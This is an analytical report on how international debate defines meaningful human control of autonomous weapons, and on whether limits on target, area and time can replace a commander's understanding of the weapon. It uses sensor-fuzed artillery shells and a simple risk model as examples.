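# Meaningful human control of autonomous weapons: how the requirements of limited context, understanding and predictability conflict

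## Meaningful human control and its component requirements

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. "Meaningful human control" is the requirement that people keep enough control over the use of force. Hardly anyone in the international debate defends weapons under no human control, but participants disagree about what control consists of. Governments, campaigners and lawyers usually define it by a list of requirements: limits on where, when and against what the weapon operates; understanding of the weapon and its surroundings; predictable behaviour; supervision; and accountability.

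The lists of requirements overlap a good deal, but they seldom settle whether control is sufficient when a weapon does well on one requirement and badly on another. Suppose a commander knows little about how a weapon's software recognises a tank, but confines the weapon to a desert valley that contains only enemy tanks. Whether she has enough control depends on whether the tight limit on where the weapon operates can make up for her limited understanding of it. A legal standard that allows this would permit different weapons from one that does not.

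### How an autonomous weapon comes to strike

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which monitors and promotes the law of armed conflict, describes how an autonomous weapon works in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, speed, weight or radar signals. The weapon applies force when these measurements match a target profile, the pattern of sensor data used to identify a target. None of this requires artificial intelligence. Landmines fit this description, as do ship-mounted guns that shoot down incoming missiles and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. A remotely piloted drone does not fit if its operator chooses each target, nor does a missile that only steers itself towards a target a person has picked.

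The user of a sensor-fuzed artillery shell may not know exactly what it will hit. *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo by the British non-governmental organisation Article 36, uses the existing SMArt 155 and BONUS 155 shells as its example. A commander chooses an area and a crew fires the shell over it. Sensors search the ground below for a set pattern, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the weapon strikes the first object that matches. Tractors, lorries and school buses also have warm engines, so the shell could strike one of them. The commander knows the area, the approximate time and the kind of object that will trigger a strike, but not which object the shell will hit or exactly where and when.

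This uncertainty would remain even if the shell worked perfectly, because the commander makes only part of the choice of target and something in the environment determines the rest. According to the ICRC (2019), the uncertainty grows as the surroundings or the task become more complex, or as the weapon gains more freedom of action in time and space. Current practice keeps it fairly small. The ICRC reports that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. It also sees these limits loosening.

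Gaps in the user's knowledge matter legally because international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, expects people to judge the attacks they launch. The rule of distinction requires them to distinguish combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate. The rule of precautions requires them to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as verifying a target or calling off an attack.

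Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026). Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal, and in November 2026 they agreed to work towards an accord by 2028 without settling whether it will be binding, according to *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026).

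### Where the phrase came from

People on both sides of the debate spoke of "human control" before the phrase "meaningful human control" came into use. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, lists several earlier uses of "human control", including a 2010 statement by experts meeting in Berlin and the US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons. It credits Article 36 with the phrase "meaningful human control".

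The founding text, Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), was a critique of British policy. A minister had told parliament that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described it as "only a small technical step" from an aircraft that finds and reports a target to one that fires on its own sensor data, and considered this lawful if the system assessed the legal principles properly. Article 36 saw that a promise of human control alone excluded very little, since somebody always sets some parameters of a mission. It therefore called for adequate information about the target area, the target and the weapon's effects; a positive human action to start the attack; and accountability for the outcome.

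The same paper noted that defenders of sensor-fuzed munitions and ship-mounted anti-missile guns, both already in service, justify them on the grounds that the operator understands how the sensor works and also controls how long or where it operates. British doctrine gave no guidance on how to combine the two to secure control. The question of how one requirement affects another has therefore existed since the phrase "meaningful human control" was introduced.

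In November 2013 the group presented its formula, "meaningful human control over individual attacks", to CCW delegates. Its memo explained "meaningful" with the example of a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. Such a person is involved in every shot but has no meaningful control over the attacks. Six months later Article 36 (2014) urged states to make the principle an explicit legal requirement. UNIDIR recorded that many states at the CCW's expert meeting that May welcomed the concept as a basis for discussion, while others wanted it developed further.

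Critics objected to the word "meaningful" as vague. In 2016 Article 36 replied that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be equally vague until states worked out what control requires, and that the adjective only signals that they need to do so. UNIDIR had suggested that a precise definition might be unnecessary, since humanitarian law manages with undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering". Amanda Musco Eklund (2020), in *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, disagreed because those older terms apply to weapons of every kind, whereas states would use "meaningful human control" to restrict a particular category of weapon that they have not managed to define either. She concluded that the concept was not yet precise enough to base a regulation on. Her objection is strong, but it counts more against loose drafting than against the idea itself, which much of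 her report tries to make more precise.

### Seven recurring elements

Musco Eklund wrote the report as a master's project at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. She read what states, organisations and expert groups had published up to November 2019, mainly their submissions to the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, and collected every statement on how people should control autonomy in weapons. Seven themes recurred: context-control, understanding the weapon, understanding the environment, predictability and reliability, human supervision with the ability to intervene, accountability, and ethical considerations. Context-control is her term for limits that people place on a weapon's task, targets, area, duration, mobility and surroundings.

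She then compared four of the more detailed positions, those of the ICRC, Article 36, the United States, and the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), an independent group of experts that advises the CCW discussions. Her comparison, in condensed wording, is below.

| Element | ICRC | iPRAW | Article 36 | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-control | Operational limits and constraints | *Empty* | Control of the space, time, duration and conditions of use | *Empty* |
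| Understanding the weapon | Its capabilities and limitations in the given circumstances | The state the system is in | The technology and the process it will apply | How its autonomy functions, and its limits, in realistic conditions |
| Understanding the environment | Situational awareness | Situational understanding | The context in which the technology will function | Proper training to understand the context |
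| Predictability and reliability | Knowledge of the consequences of use; likelihood of failure | These determine how much control is necessary | Responds in expected ways; not prone to failure | Functions as anticipated against adversaries who adapt |
| Supervision and intervention | Supervision, with power to intervene and deactivate | Option to intervene where necessary | Timely judgement and potential for timely intervention | Clear procedures for switching functions on and off |
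| Accountability | *Empty* | Authority and accountability of operators and commanders | An accountability framework of a certain standard | *Empty* |
| Ethics and dignity | Human agency and moral responsibility | Human dignity as a legal requirement | *Empty* | *Empty* |

Six of the twenty-eight boxes are empty. Musco Eklund warns that an actor may have addressed the topic in material she did not analyse, so an empty box does not show that the actor rejected the requirement. Some of the missing positions are easy to find. In its 2013 memo, Article 36 asked whether mechanical "kill decisions" are consistent with human dignity, and in its 2026 paper, the ICRC holds people accountable for judging whether an attack is lawful.

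The two blanks under context-control matter most here. The United States blank is misleading, because Musco Eklund's own account of the 2012 directive includes a limit on context. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame that matches the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask an operator for further input. The iPRAW blank reflects a real difference of approach. The panel considers context very important, but as a measure of how much control people need. It argues that two weapons with the same autonomous function call for different degrees of situational understanding if they operate in different places. On this view, the operator needs to understand the context, while the ICRC and Article 36 also want people to restrict it.

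All four agree that somebody must understand the weapon and its surroundings, but they ask for different depths of knowledge. The US directive calls for an interface that trained operators can readily understand, and for training in what the system can and cannot do. iPRAW does not expect operators to follow the software, but it expects the design to show them why the system produced a particular outcome, which is much harder to achieve for a weapon that relies on machine learning. Article 36 also asks for knowledge of the attack's purpose and of the kinds of object the weapon will treat as targets, including objects the commander never meant to hit. iPRAW and the European Union accept that knowledge may be spread across a military organisation, so that no single operator holds all of it.

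The sources differ most on predictability, although the table row does not show this. For iPRAW, the amount of human control a weapon needs depends on how predictable it is, so a less predictable weapon might still be acceptable if people watched it more closely. The ICRC treats predictability as a threshold. It considers a weapon that changes its own functioning after activation, for example by setting itself new goals, inherently unpredictable and therefore unlawful. The United States judges predictability by whether the system reliably does what its users intended.

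The four also use "predictability" in different senses. Article 36's entry concerns how the technology responds, while the ICRC's concerns the consequences of using it. UNIDIR had already separated the two in 2014, noting that a system's action may be predictable even when its result in a particular environment is surprising. For example, a landmine's behaviour is entirely predictable because it explodes under anything heavy enough. It is also reliable, meaning that it performs consistently without failing, but the people who laid it cannot predict whom it will kill.

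The comparison also goes only as far as late 2019. In 2021 the ICRC turned its elements into proposals for binding law. These included a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and limits on the targets, duration, area and scale of use of weapons that are not banned. The 2026 paper keeps this combination of bans and limits.

### Predictability as the goal

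Musco Eklund lists predictability as one of seven elements but suggests that it might be a "goal-element" that the others serve. Limiting the context makes the outcome more predictable, as do knowing the weapon and knowing the place where it will operate.

Heather Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes had come close to the same idea in their 2016 briefing paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They wrote that predictable outcomes depend on "understanding or controlling" the specific context in which a technology functions. The "or" matters because, if predictability is the goal and the other elements are means to it, people can in principle choose among the means. A commander who cannot learn much about an area might fence it off instead.

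This reading has limits. Supervision lets people act when their forecast turns out wrong, but it does not make an attack more foreseeable at launch. Accountability mostly applies after the attack. A foreseeable outcome can also be unacceptable, as when a commander is certain that a weapon will hit a school bus. Musco Eklund's concluding chapter identifies a different common purpose: all the elements help people make the legal assessments that existing law requires and adapt their operations accordingly. On that account, understanding matters in its own right, because a person needs to understand what she is judging as well as have an accurate forecast of it. How far predictability can make up for a lack of understanding depends largely on which of the two purposes control is meant to serve.

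### Control over what?

Musco Eklund found that people who use the phrase "meaningful human control" often don't specify what humans should control. They may want control over the use of force in general, the weapon, its critical functions (selecting and attacking targets), each attack, or the effects. Article 36 has explicitly meant individual attacks from the start. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) describes the weapons of concern as those that would select and engage targets without such control, so it applies the phrase to the critical functions. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) calls for a close connection between the user's intent and the eventual consequences in a specific attack, which covers both the attack and its effects. The United States avoids the term "human control", prefers "appropriate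 levels of human judgment", and focuses on whether the effects match what people intended.

Whether a sensor-fuzed shell is under human control depends on the object of control. Nobody controls its critical functions after launch, since its sensors select the vehicle and no one can recall it. If the object is the attack, a human may well be in control, because a commander chose the place, time and target profile for one limited operation. If the object is the effects, the answer depends on what other vehicles with warm engines might drive through the area.

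Armies have used weapons like this one for decades without much controversy, so Sweden resisted definitions and control requirements that would condemn them, and maintained that people can exercise meaningful control before launch. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, disagreed, and gave control applied only at initial deployment as an example of control that is not meaningful. The two sides are asking about control over different things, so better definitions of "predictable" or "understand" would not settle the argument, and neither would agreement on every fact about the shell.

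### Replacement, dependence and obstruction

Musco Eklund ends with open questions about how the elements relate to one another. For example, she asks whether context-control can make a weapon so predictable that nobody needs to supervise it after launch. To compare the arguments, this report uses a working classification of its own that divides such questions into three kinds.

One requirement can replace another if more of the first allows less of the second without reducing overall control. Her question about supervision and the case of the commander in the desert valley both concern replacement. Where such replacement is possible, a legal standard could set an overall level of control and let armed forces choose the mix of requirements.

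Dependence is a stricter relation, in which people cannot meet one requirement at all without some measure of the other. The ICRC, for example, argues that commanders can assess every strike a weapon might make only if strict constraints have first reduced the number of possible outcomes. Where requirements are related this way, a standard would need to set a minimum for each, because more of one could not make up for the absence of the other.

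One requirement obstructs another when meeting the first makes the second harder to meet. The published lists give little sign of this, perhaps because their drafters think of the elements as adding up; Article 36 wrote in 2016 that they contribute "cumulatively" to control. Yet obstruction can arise from the American requirement that a weapon function as anticipated against adversaries who adapt. An engineer might try to meet it with software that keeps learning during the operation, but the ICRC warns that such a weapon may apply force in ways its user did not foresee. The user would then have lost her grasp of the weapon's behaviour because the engineer tried to secure the intended effects. When two requirements conflict in this way, drafters of a legal standard have to rank them or prohibit weapons that cannot meet both.

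The same two requirements can be related in more than one of these ways. The commander who sends a poorly understood weapon into the valley is relying on the limited context to replace understanding of the weapon. But to be sure that the valley is a safe place to use it, she has to understand the weapon well enough to know whether its target profile also matches a herder's truck.

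## How limits on targets, area and time make effects foreseeable

Limits that people set in advance narrow the strikes an autonomous weapon could make, ideally until the user has considered every possible strike and would accept any of them. Even with these limits, the user does not know exactly what the weapon will strike, where or when.

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sorted these limits into three groups for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC. Controls on the weapon's parameters restrict its targets, area, duration and effects, and include fail-safe mechanisms that shut it down if it malfunctions or leaves its boundaries. Controls on the environment keep civilians and the weapon apart. Controls through human–machine interaction let people watch the weapon and stop it. Musco Eklund's term "context-control"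 corresponds roughly to the first two groups.

These measures are all meant to give the user "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects. At a workshop in June 2019, SIPRI and the ICRC tested combinations of them on fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, and no single combination suited every case. Boulanin and colleagues concluded that most situations call for measures from all three groups, and that where one group is weak, the others may have to compensate. How far they can compensate depends on which uncertainty each limit removes.

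### Limits on the target

A limit on targets reduces uncertainty about what the weapon will hit. People decide which type of object it may attack, such as tanks, and engineers translate that decision into a target profile. A narrower profile matches fewer civilian objects, although a very narrow one may miss tanks that have cold engines or camouflage. Engineers can add a no-strike list of places such as schools and hospitals, but it protects only those that somebody has mapped.

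Even a perfect target profile cannot always establish that an object is a lawful target. Humanitarian law allows attacks on objects that contribute effectively to military action by their nature, location, purpose or use, if destroying them offers a definite military advantage. A warship contributes by its nature, but a house may become a lawful target while enemy soldiers use it, and it loses that status when they leave. Its size and shape stay the same, so a sensor that measures physical properties cannot detect the change.

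The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that an army briefly uses to carry troops. That use can make the bus a lawful target, but the bus returns to purely civilian use before the weapon strikes. The ICRC therefore wants states to confine autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships, as earlier drafts of the Geneva text did. The restriction would make the delay between activation and strike matter less, because a tank's military nature does not change within a few hours.

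Boulanin and colleagues similarly argue that if a target profile captures only naval vessels or incoming missiles, a user may reasonably assume that whatever matches it will remain a military objective for as long as the weapon operates. She could not assume this about a bridge without controlling the surroundings in real time.

The argument is persuasive about changes of status, but it does not address mistaken recognition. A commander may restrict a shell to tanks, but its sensors may still identify a tractor as a tank. A strike on a real tank may also be unlawful, since the crew may be surrendering or civilians may be standing beside it. The ICRC claims only that the risk is significantly lower. The restriction would also prevent armed forces from using autonomous weapons against some lawful targets. For example, a civilian pickup truck with a machine gun mounted on the back is a military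 target only because of how it is used, so a person would have to select it.

The ICRC also proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, partly for the same reason. A soldier gains protection the moment she surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, and sensors cannot easily detect that change.

### Limits on area, duration and number of attacks

Limiting the area reduces uncertainty about where a strike will fall and what will be near it. A commander can study the roads and settlements of one valley far more thoroughly than those of a province. She can keep the weapon in the valley by fixing it in place, steering it by remote control or programming a boundary.

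Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) proposes that states, in their legal reviews of new weapons, ask whether the weapon's area of operation is small enough for a commander to evaluate the specific strikes it might make there. The acceptable size depends on the setting, since a commander can assess a much larger area of empty sea than of a town.

The commander's information has to stay true for as long as the weapon operates. An aerial photograph of an empty road at noon is poor evidence that the road will be empty at five. The longer a weapon operates, the more likely it is that civilians will arrive or soldiers will surrender, and a weapon that can move can also cover a larger area. Boulanin and colleagues would compensate for long operation with narrower target profiles, tighter spatial limits, fail-safe mechanisms and controls on the environment. Article 36 similarly argues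 that a weapon with a broad target profile may need a smaller area and a shorter time than one with a narrow profile.

A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage if a forecast is wrong, but it does not make any particular strike easier to foresee. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans most weapons that scatter smaller explosive charges, contains a cap of this kind. It exempts a munition with fewer than ten submunitions if each weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic mechanisms for destroying and deactivating itself (Jenzen-Jones, 2021, *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions*). The exemption covers the BONUS artillery shell, which carries two sensor-fuzed warheads, but not the American CBU-105 bomb, which carries forty.

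Jenzen-Jones cites critics who find the treaty's limits on number and weight largely arbitrary, and he adds that an army may use more munitions to achieve the same result. He has a point, because the limits apply to each munition and not to the attack as a whole. Twenty BONUS shells carry as many warheads as one CBU-105.

### Keeping civilians out

None of the limits described so far guarantees that the area is free of legally protected people and objects. Excluding civilians from the area addresses this uncertainty directly, and it helps even if the sensors are poor, because the weapon then has no school buses to mistake for tanks.

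A commander can use a weapon where there are no civilians or try to keep civilians out of the area. At sea and in the air, armed forces declare exclusion zones and use radar and radio to keep civilian ships and aircraft away from air-defence weapons. On land they can put up fences and signs or broadcast warnings. Boulanin and colleagues point out that armies took similar measures around minefields but still failed to protect civilians adequately, and that states banned anti-personnel mines in a 1997 treaty. Minefields probably did worse than exclusion zones largely because they last longer. A ship's crew can enforce a zone while its guns are switched on, but a minefield may stay active for years after the soldiers who fenced it have gone.

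In towns, a commander can seldom keep civilians out of an area reliably, and an enemy can interfere with the attempt anywhere. Keeping civilians out also doesn't protect soldiers who surrender inside the area. Boulanin and colleagues therefore insist that users must still make the legal judgements about an attack, however well they have cleared the area.

### Inside a sensor-fuzed shell

The BONUS shell, which BAE Systems Bofors of Sweden makes with the French company Nexter, combines several of these limits. Musco Eklund uses it to illustrate context-control, noting that before firing, people program the target profile, choose the position of the target, observe the weather and calculate the shell's trajectory. These steps determine roughly which patch of ground the shell will search, and when.

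According to Jenzen-Jones, the shell ejects two containers between 800 and 2,200 metres above the target area, and these release the submunitions. Each submunition unfolds small wings and falls at 45 metres a second while spinning 15 times a second, so that its sensors sweep the ground in a narrowing spiral. The search covers 32,000 square metres, about four and a half football pitches, in less than four seconds. Infrared sensors measure an object's heat and, from the Mark II version onwards, a laser measures its profile.

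The submunition rejects any object that is too tall, too low or too wide, or whose heat lies outside the set range. If an object's size and heat both match, the warhead fires a metal slug at it from above at more than two kilometres a second. If nothing matches, the submunition destroys itself after a set time or when it hits the ground. Its sensors and software therefore determine which matching vehicle it strikes, if any, and exactly where and when.

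The design thus limits the target, area, duration and number of attacks, but leaves the commander to exclude civilians. Her role matters because the weapon recognizes targets imperfectly. Jenzen-Jones, drawing on a 2009 assessment, writes that recent sensor-fuzed munitions are better at distinguishing military from civilian vehicles, but that older ones still in service do this poorly. He also raises the open question of whether the warhead still fires its slug when such a weapon self-destructs after finding no target and, if so, where the slug goes.

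Sweden regards this kind of human control before launch as adequate. Musco Eklund chose BONUS as the example; the Swedish statements she summarises concern existing weapons more generally. Sweden also held that humans should never be "out of the loop" in decisions on the use of force. These two positions are consistent only if the decision to use force is the decision to fire.

Sweden's later statements are compatible with this view. At the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in 2021, Sweden called for meaningful human control throughout a weapon's life cycle. That is consistent with control through design, programming and aiming, though it could also include control after launch. Sweden has also supported a two-tier approach that separates weapons nobody can use lawfully from weapons with autonomous features that states should regulate. BONUS would presumably be one of the regulated weapons.

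Sweden's argument deserves close examination because Sweden has an interest in the shell, which it helps to produce and keeps buying. Army Recognition reported in *Sweden Strengthens Artillery with BAE Systems BONUS Precision Anti Armor Guided Shells* (2025) that the country had signed a contract worth about $62 million, its third order since 2017. Sweden's appeal to decades of uncontroversial use is also weaker for BONUS than for some other weapons. According to Jenzen-Jones, no one had used BONUS in combat by 2021, so it had no battlefield record when Sweden made the argument in 2018.

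The better defence of BONUS is that it searches a small area for a few seconds. Boulanin and colleagues accept that supervision may be unnecessary for weapons that attack objects, in narrow circumstances where the other controls make it sufficiently certain that protected people and objects are not at risk. A BONUS shell aimed at a tank column in open country could meet that condition. They also write that all existing autonomous weapons operate under direct human supervision, which is wrong if BONUS counts as one. But this defence depends on the limits on area and time, so it would not justify giving the same sensors to a weapon that circles a district for five hours, even though people would still have programmed its profile and chosen its area before launch.

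### An illustrative model

A simple model shows how the limits combine. It is illustrative and uses invented numbers:

E = r × A × T × p

E is the expected number of wrongful attacks in one operation. The rate r is the number of protected objects resembling the target profile that appear per square kilometre per hour. A is the area in square kilometres, T is the time in hours, and p is the chance that the weapon mistakes one of these lookalikes for a target.

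Suppose a weapon searches 10 square kilometres for 5 hours, with r = 0.02 and p = 0.05. On average it encounters 0.02 × 10 × 5 = 1 lookalike, so E = 0.05, or one wrongful attack in 20 operations. If the commander confines it to 1 square kilometre and half an hour, the expected number of lookalikes falls to 0.01 and E falls to 0.0005, or one wrongful attack in 2,000 operations.

Suppose the sensors are so bad that the weapon attacks every lookalike, which makes p = 1. Under the tight limits E is still only 0.01, a fifth of the figure for the better sensors on the long search, because p is twenty times higher but the product of area and time is a hundred times smaller. The comparison is only as accurate as the commander's estimates of r and p, since an error in either changes E in the same proportion.

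A narrower target profile lowers r, because fewer civilian objects resemble it, and better sensors lower p. Excluding civilians also lowers r, in the ideal case to zero. The formula has no term for a cap on attacks, because the model assumes that the weapon never runs out of munitions. E may therefore be slightly too high for a weapon with two warheads, which can make at most two wrongful attacks.

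The model assumes a constant rate across the area and period. Real traffic follows roads and timetables, so a commander who cuts the area by nine tenths but keeps the only road hardly reduces the traffic. The model also treats encounters as independent, although buses may travel in convoy and a weapon that misidentifies one bus will probably misidentify the next one of the same model. Wrongful attacks would then be more likely to come several at a time, even if the average number stayed the same.

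E does not count civilians whom the weapon injures while hitting a genuine target, or protected vehicles that were already parked in the area at the start. For a shell like BONUS, parked vehicles are a larger concern than arriving ones, because very little can drive into the area during a four-second search. The relevant period starts when somebody last checked the ground.

If an observer saw the area empty ten minutes before the search, T is a sixth of an hour. With r = 0.02, an area of 0.032 square kilometres and p = 1, E is about 0.0001. Halving the search time would barely change this figure, but checking the area five minutes before the search instead of ten would halve it.

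### What tight limits cost

The same arithmetic applies to the vehicles the commander wants to hit. Suppose enemy vehicles appear at a rate of 0.2 per square kilometre per hour and the weapon recognises all of them. The long search finds 10 on average and the short one finds 0.1, so about nine short searches in ten find nothing. With p = 0.05, both searches result in one wrongful attack for every 200 enemy vehicles destroyed.

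Reducing area and time therefore makes each operation safer without making the weapon better at distinguishing targets from civilians. The commander would need about a hundred short searches to destroy as many vehicles as the long one, and their combined risk would be the same. She can reduce that risk only by checking again before each launch and sending the weapon where she has found enemy vehicles and no civilians.

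Stationary targets suit this approach. In Iraq in 2003, the US Army fired 108 rounds of SADARM, a sensor-fuzed shell similar to BONUS, and destroyed 48 vehicles. Jenzen-Jones quotes two artillery officers who reported that commanders asked for SADARM instead of massed artillery to destroy stationary vehicles. Moving vehicles are harder to hit. A circular search area of 32,000 square metres has a radius of about 100 metres. A tank driving at 30 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 12 seconds, so it may leave the area while the shell is still in the air.

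When commanders are unsure where the targets are, they need more area, more time or more munitions. Jenzen-Jones considers wide coverage one of the main advantages of sensor-fuzed weapons. Near Kirkuk in April 2003, an American air controller faced vehicles, guns and soldiers spread along a four-kilometre ridge. He called for sixteen CBU-105 bombs, which carry 640 warheads between them, and said afterwards that they had destroyed more in five minutes than he could have destroyed with sixteen ordinary or satellite-guided bombs. His account comes from the manufacturer's publicity, but it illustrates why wide coverage appeals to commanders. Each warhead searches for no more than about eight seconds, so the search time stayed short while the area and the number of possible strikes grew. A loitering munition, by contrast, has few warheads and searches for a long time.

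Tight limits hurt some uses of autonomy more than others. According to Boulanin and colleagues, autonomy's military advantages are speed and the ability to keep operating where remote control is not viable. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles needs the speed, but it loses little under tight limits because it works close to the ship against objects that are military by nature. The same limits would defeat most of the purpose of a weapon that hunts mobile launchers far behind enemy lines.

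The enemy is also likely to jam the radio link to such a weapon, which would prevent its operator from supervising it. Boulanin and colleagues argue that possible jamming increases the need for restrictions on targets and for fail-safes. Commanders would thus have the strongest military reason to loosen the limits in the operations where they could least rely on supervision instead.

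## Whether tighter limits can replace understanding

A commander who does not understand a weapon well can place tighter limits on its use. This is attractive because the weapon's software may be too complex for any user to follow, while anyone can restrict it to a smaller area. Whether tighter limits work depends on what she does not understand about the weapon.

### The case for replacement

Mark Roorda's *NATO's Targeting Process* (2015) makes the fullest argument that tighter limits can replace understanding. Roorda starts from the law, which regulates the effects of an attack. No rule requires the weapon itself to tell soldiers from civilians, so an army may lawfully use a crude weapon where it is unlikely to hit anyone it should not. People have to make that judgement before the point of "no return", after which they can no longer influence the direct violent effects. A sniper reaches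 this point on pulling the trigger. With a platform that finds and attacks tanks by itself, an army reaches it at launch, perhaps long before the platform fires.

Before then, planners can reduce uncertainty by gathering more intelligence and setting the kinds of limits already described. Roorda expects commanders to rely on such limits most when they understand the weapon least, and he calls the result a paradox. A commander may restrict a sophisticated weapon more than a simple one, even though it may be able to handle complex missions, because she cannot tell how it would respond.

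The model of expected wrongful attacks, E = r × A × T × p, supports him. Suppose civilian lookalikes appear at the earlier rate (r = 0.02) and the weapon attacks every one of them (p = 1). If the commander confines it to one square kilometre for half an hour, E is still only 0.01. She can calculate this without knowing how good the sensors are, because she has assumed the highest possible p, and nothing she later learns about p can raise the estimate.

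Soldiers also routinely use weapons whose workings they do not know. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre criticised this standard in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), arguing that people have fought without perfect, real-time awareness since at least the invention of the catapult. One of their modern examples is a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too far away to see, with sensors and computers supplying all the information for the decision and another computer guiding the missile.

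This precedent is good evidence that people can control a weapon without knowing its inner workings, but poor evidence that they can do so without knowing how it behaves. Horowitz and Scharre consider such pilots in control partly because trained operators clearly understand how the weapon will function in certain environments and what its limitations are. The pilot may be unable to explain how the missile's seeker works, but she knows when it is likely to fail.

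### What the limits depend on

Choosing the right limits takes knowledge too. A commander who knows nothing about the target profile cannot tell which civilian objects resemble it, so she cannot estimate r.

She can avoid this problem by treating every protected object as a lookalike. Suppose civilian vehicles of all kinds appear at a rate of 0.2 per square kilometre per hour, ten times the rate of those that resemble the target. In the narrow box with p = 1, E is then 0.2 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.1, or one wrongful attack in ten operations. In an uninhabited desert, even this cautious estimate would be close to zero, and her ignorance of the profile would matter little. If she knows less about the weapon, she therefore needs to use it in an emptier place and be more certain that the place is empty.

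Assuming the worst about the sensors does not help if the limits themselves fail. The values of A and T depend on a prediction that the weapon will stay inside its boundary and stop on time. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that both safeguards fail and the weapon searches 10 square kilometres for five hours. In that case, with r = 0.02 and p = 1, it would make one wrongful attack on average. Over all operations, E becomes 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.02, which is double its value without the fault.

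The commander therefore needs to know how reliable the boundary and the timer are, even if she knows nothing about how the weapon recognises tanks. This is a much smaller demand, because engineers can test a timer more easily than a target recogniser against everything it might meet. The boundary may be harder to verify if it depends on satellite navigation, which an enemy can jam.

Roorda's own account contains this dependence. He writes that the person who decides at the point of no return relies on knowing at least the current situation, the weapon's expected functioning and effects, how the situation may change before the effects occur, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the law and the mission require. If she is not convinced that the effects will be acceptable, she should postpone or cancel the attack. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) similarly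 demands that operators know a system to be reliable and appropriate to its context.

Tighter limits can compensate for a commander's ignorance about a weapon only if somebody has noticed that ignorance. Roorda's cautious commander tightens the limits because she knows that she does not understand the weapon. A commander who wrongly believes that the weapon can tell tractors from tanks has no reason to tighten them.

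### When civilians arrive

Suppose the commander has chosen the narrow box and assumed that the weapon attacks every lookalike, but doesn't know that fighting elsewhere has driven families onto the valley road, raising r from 0.02 to 1. E is now 1 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, or an average of one wrongful attack in every two operations. The risk has risen fiftyfold, although the limits on area and time have not changed.

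An error about the place can be worse than an error about the sensors because r has no upper limit. If she had believed that p was 0.05 and it turned out to be 1, its maximum, E would have been twenty times higher than she expected. A road full of refugees may carry hundreds of vehicles an hour, so she has no natural worst case to plan for. Good sensors would provide some protection, since with p = 0.05 the arrival of the families raises E only to 0.025.

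She could tighten the limits further, but to bring E back to 0.01 with r = 1 and p = 1, she would have to reduce the product of area and time to 0.01, for example by allowing one square kilometre for 36 seconds. Because T counts from the last check of the ground, an observer would have to look at the valley no more than 36 seconds before the search ends, so in practice the limit works by giving her more recent knowledge of the surroundings.

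She would not need to look again if she reduced only the area. She could keep the half hour and confine the weapon to 0.02 square kilometres, a square about 140 metres across. The calculated result would be the same, but it would not hold if the square contained the road. She could also close the road, which would cap r, but she would then need to know that the roadblock was holding.

Tight limits can largely make up for not knowing how the weapon recognises targets, as long as the area is nearly empty of protected people and objects and the weapon reliably stays within its boundary and time limit. They are a poor substitute for knowing who is in the area or may enter it, unless the area is so small or so well closed off that civilians can hardly be there. Even then, somebody has to know the place to establish that.

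### Kwik's sequence

Jonathan Kwik, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, developed a framework that relates the elements to each other. In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), he reviewed statements and literature from 2013 to 2021, started from Musco Eklund's categories and arranged the resulting elements in the order in which a commander makes decisions. He thought she had noticed some of the causal links between her elements but had not pursued them.

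The sequence starts with awareness, which covers the weapon, the environment and how they interact, including how the enemy might disrupt the weapon. Awareness informs "weaponeering", the military term for choosing the means to attack a target. At this stage the commander can still reject the autonomous weapon. If she chooses it, she moves on to context control, where she adjusts the weapon's settings and limits its area and time of operation. Kwik also includes a live link to a human operator in this step, noting that experts disagree on whether control requires one. Awareness and context control make prediction possible, and accountability results from all the earlier steps.

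Kwik writes that the elements "cannot be fulfilled out of sequence", which seems to rule out replacing understanding with tighter limits, since the limits would have to come after it. Yet he also cites Roorda's cautious commander and concludes that much stricter context control can compensate for deficient awareness.

The two statements are compatible if the sequence fixes only the order of the steps, not how much of each a commander needs. In the framework, prediction depends on both awareness and context control, so more of one can offset less of the other. But awareness also informs context control, so a commander with very little awareness will tend to set bad limits. Under the framework, tighter limits can therefore replace some of a commander's awareness but not all of it.

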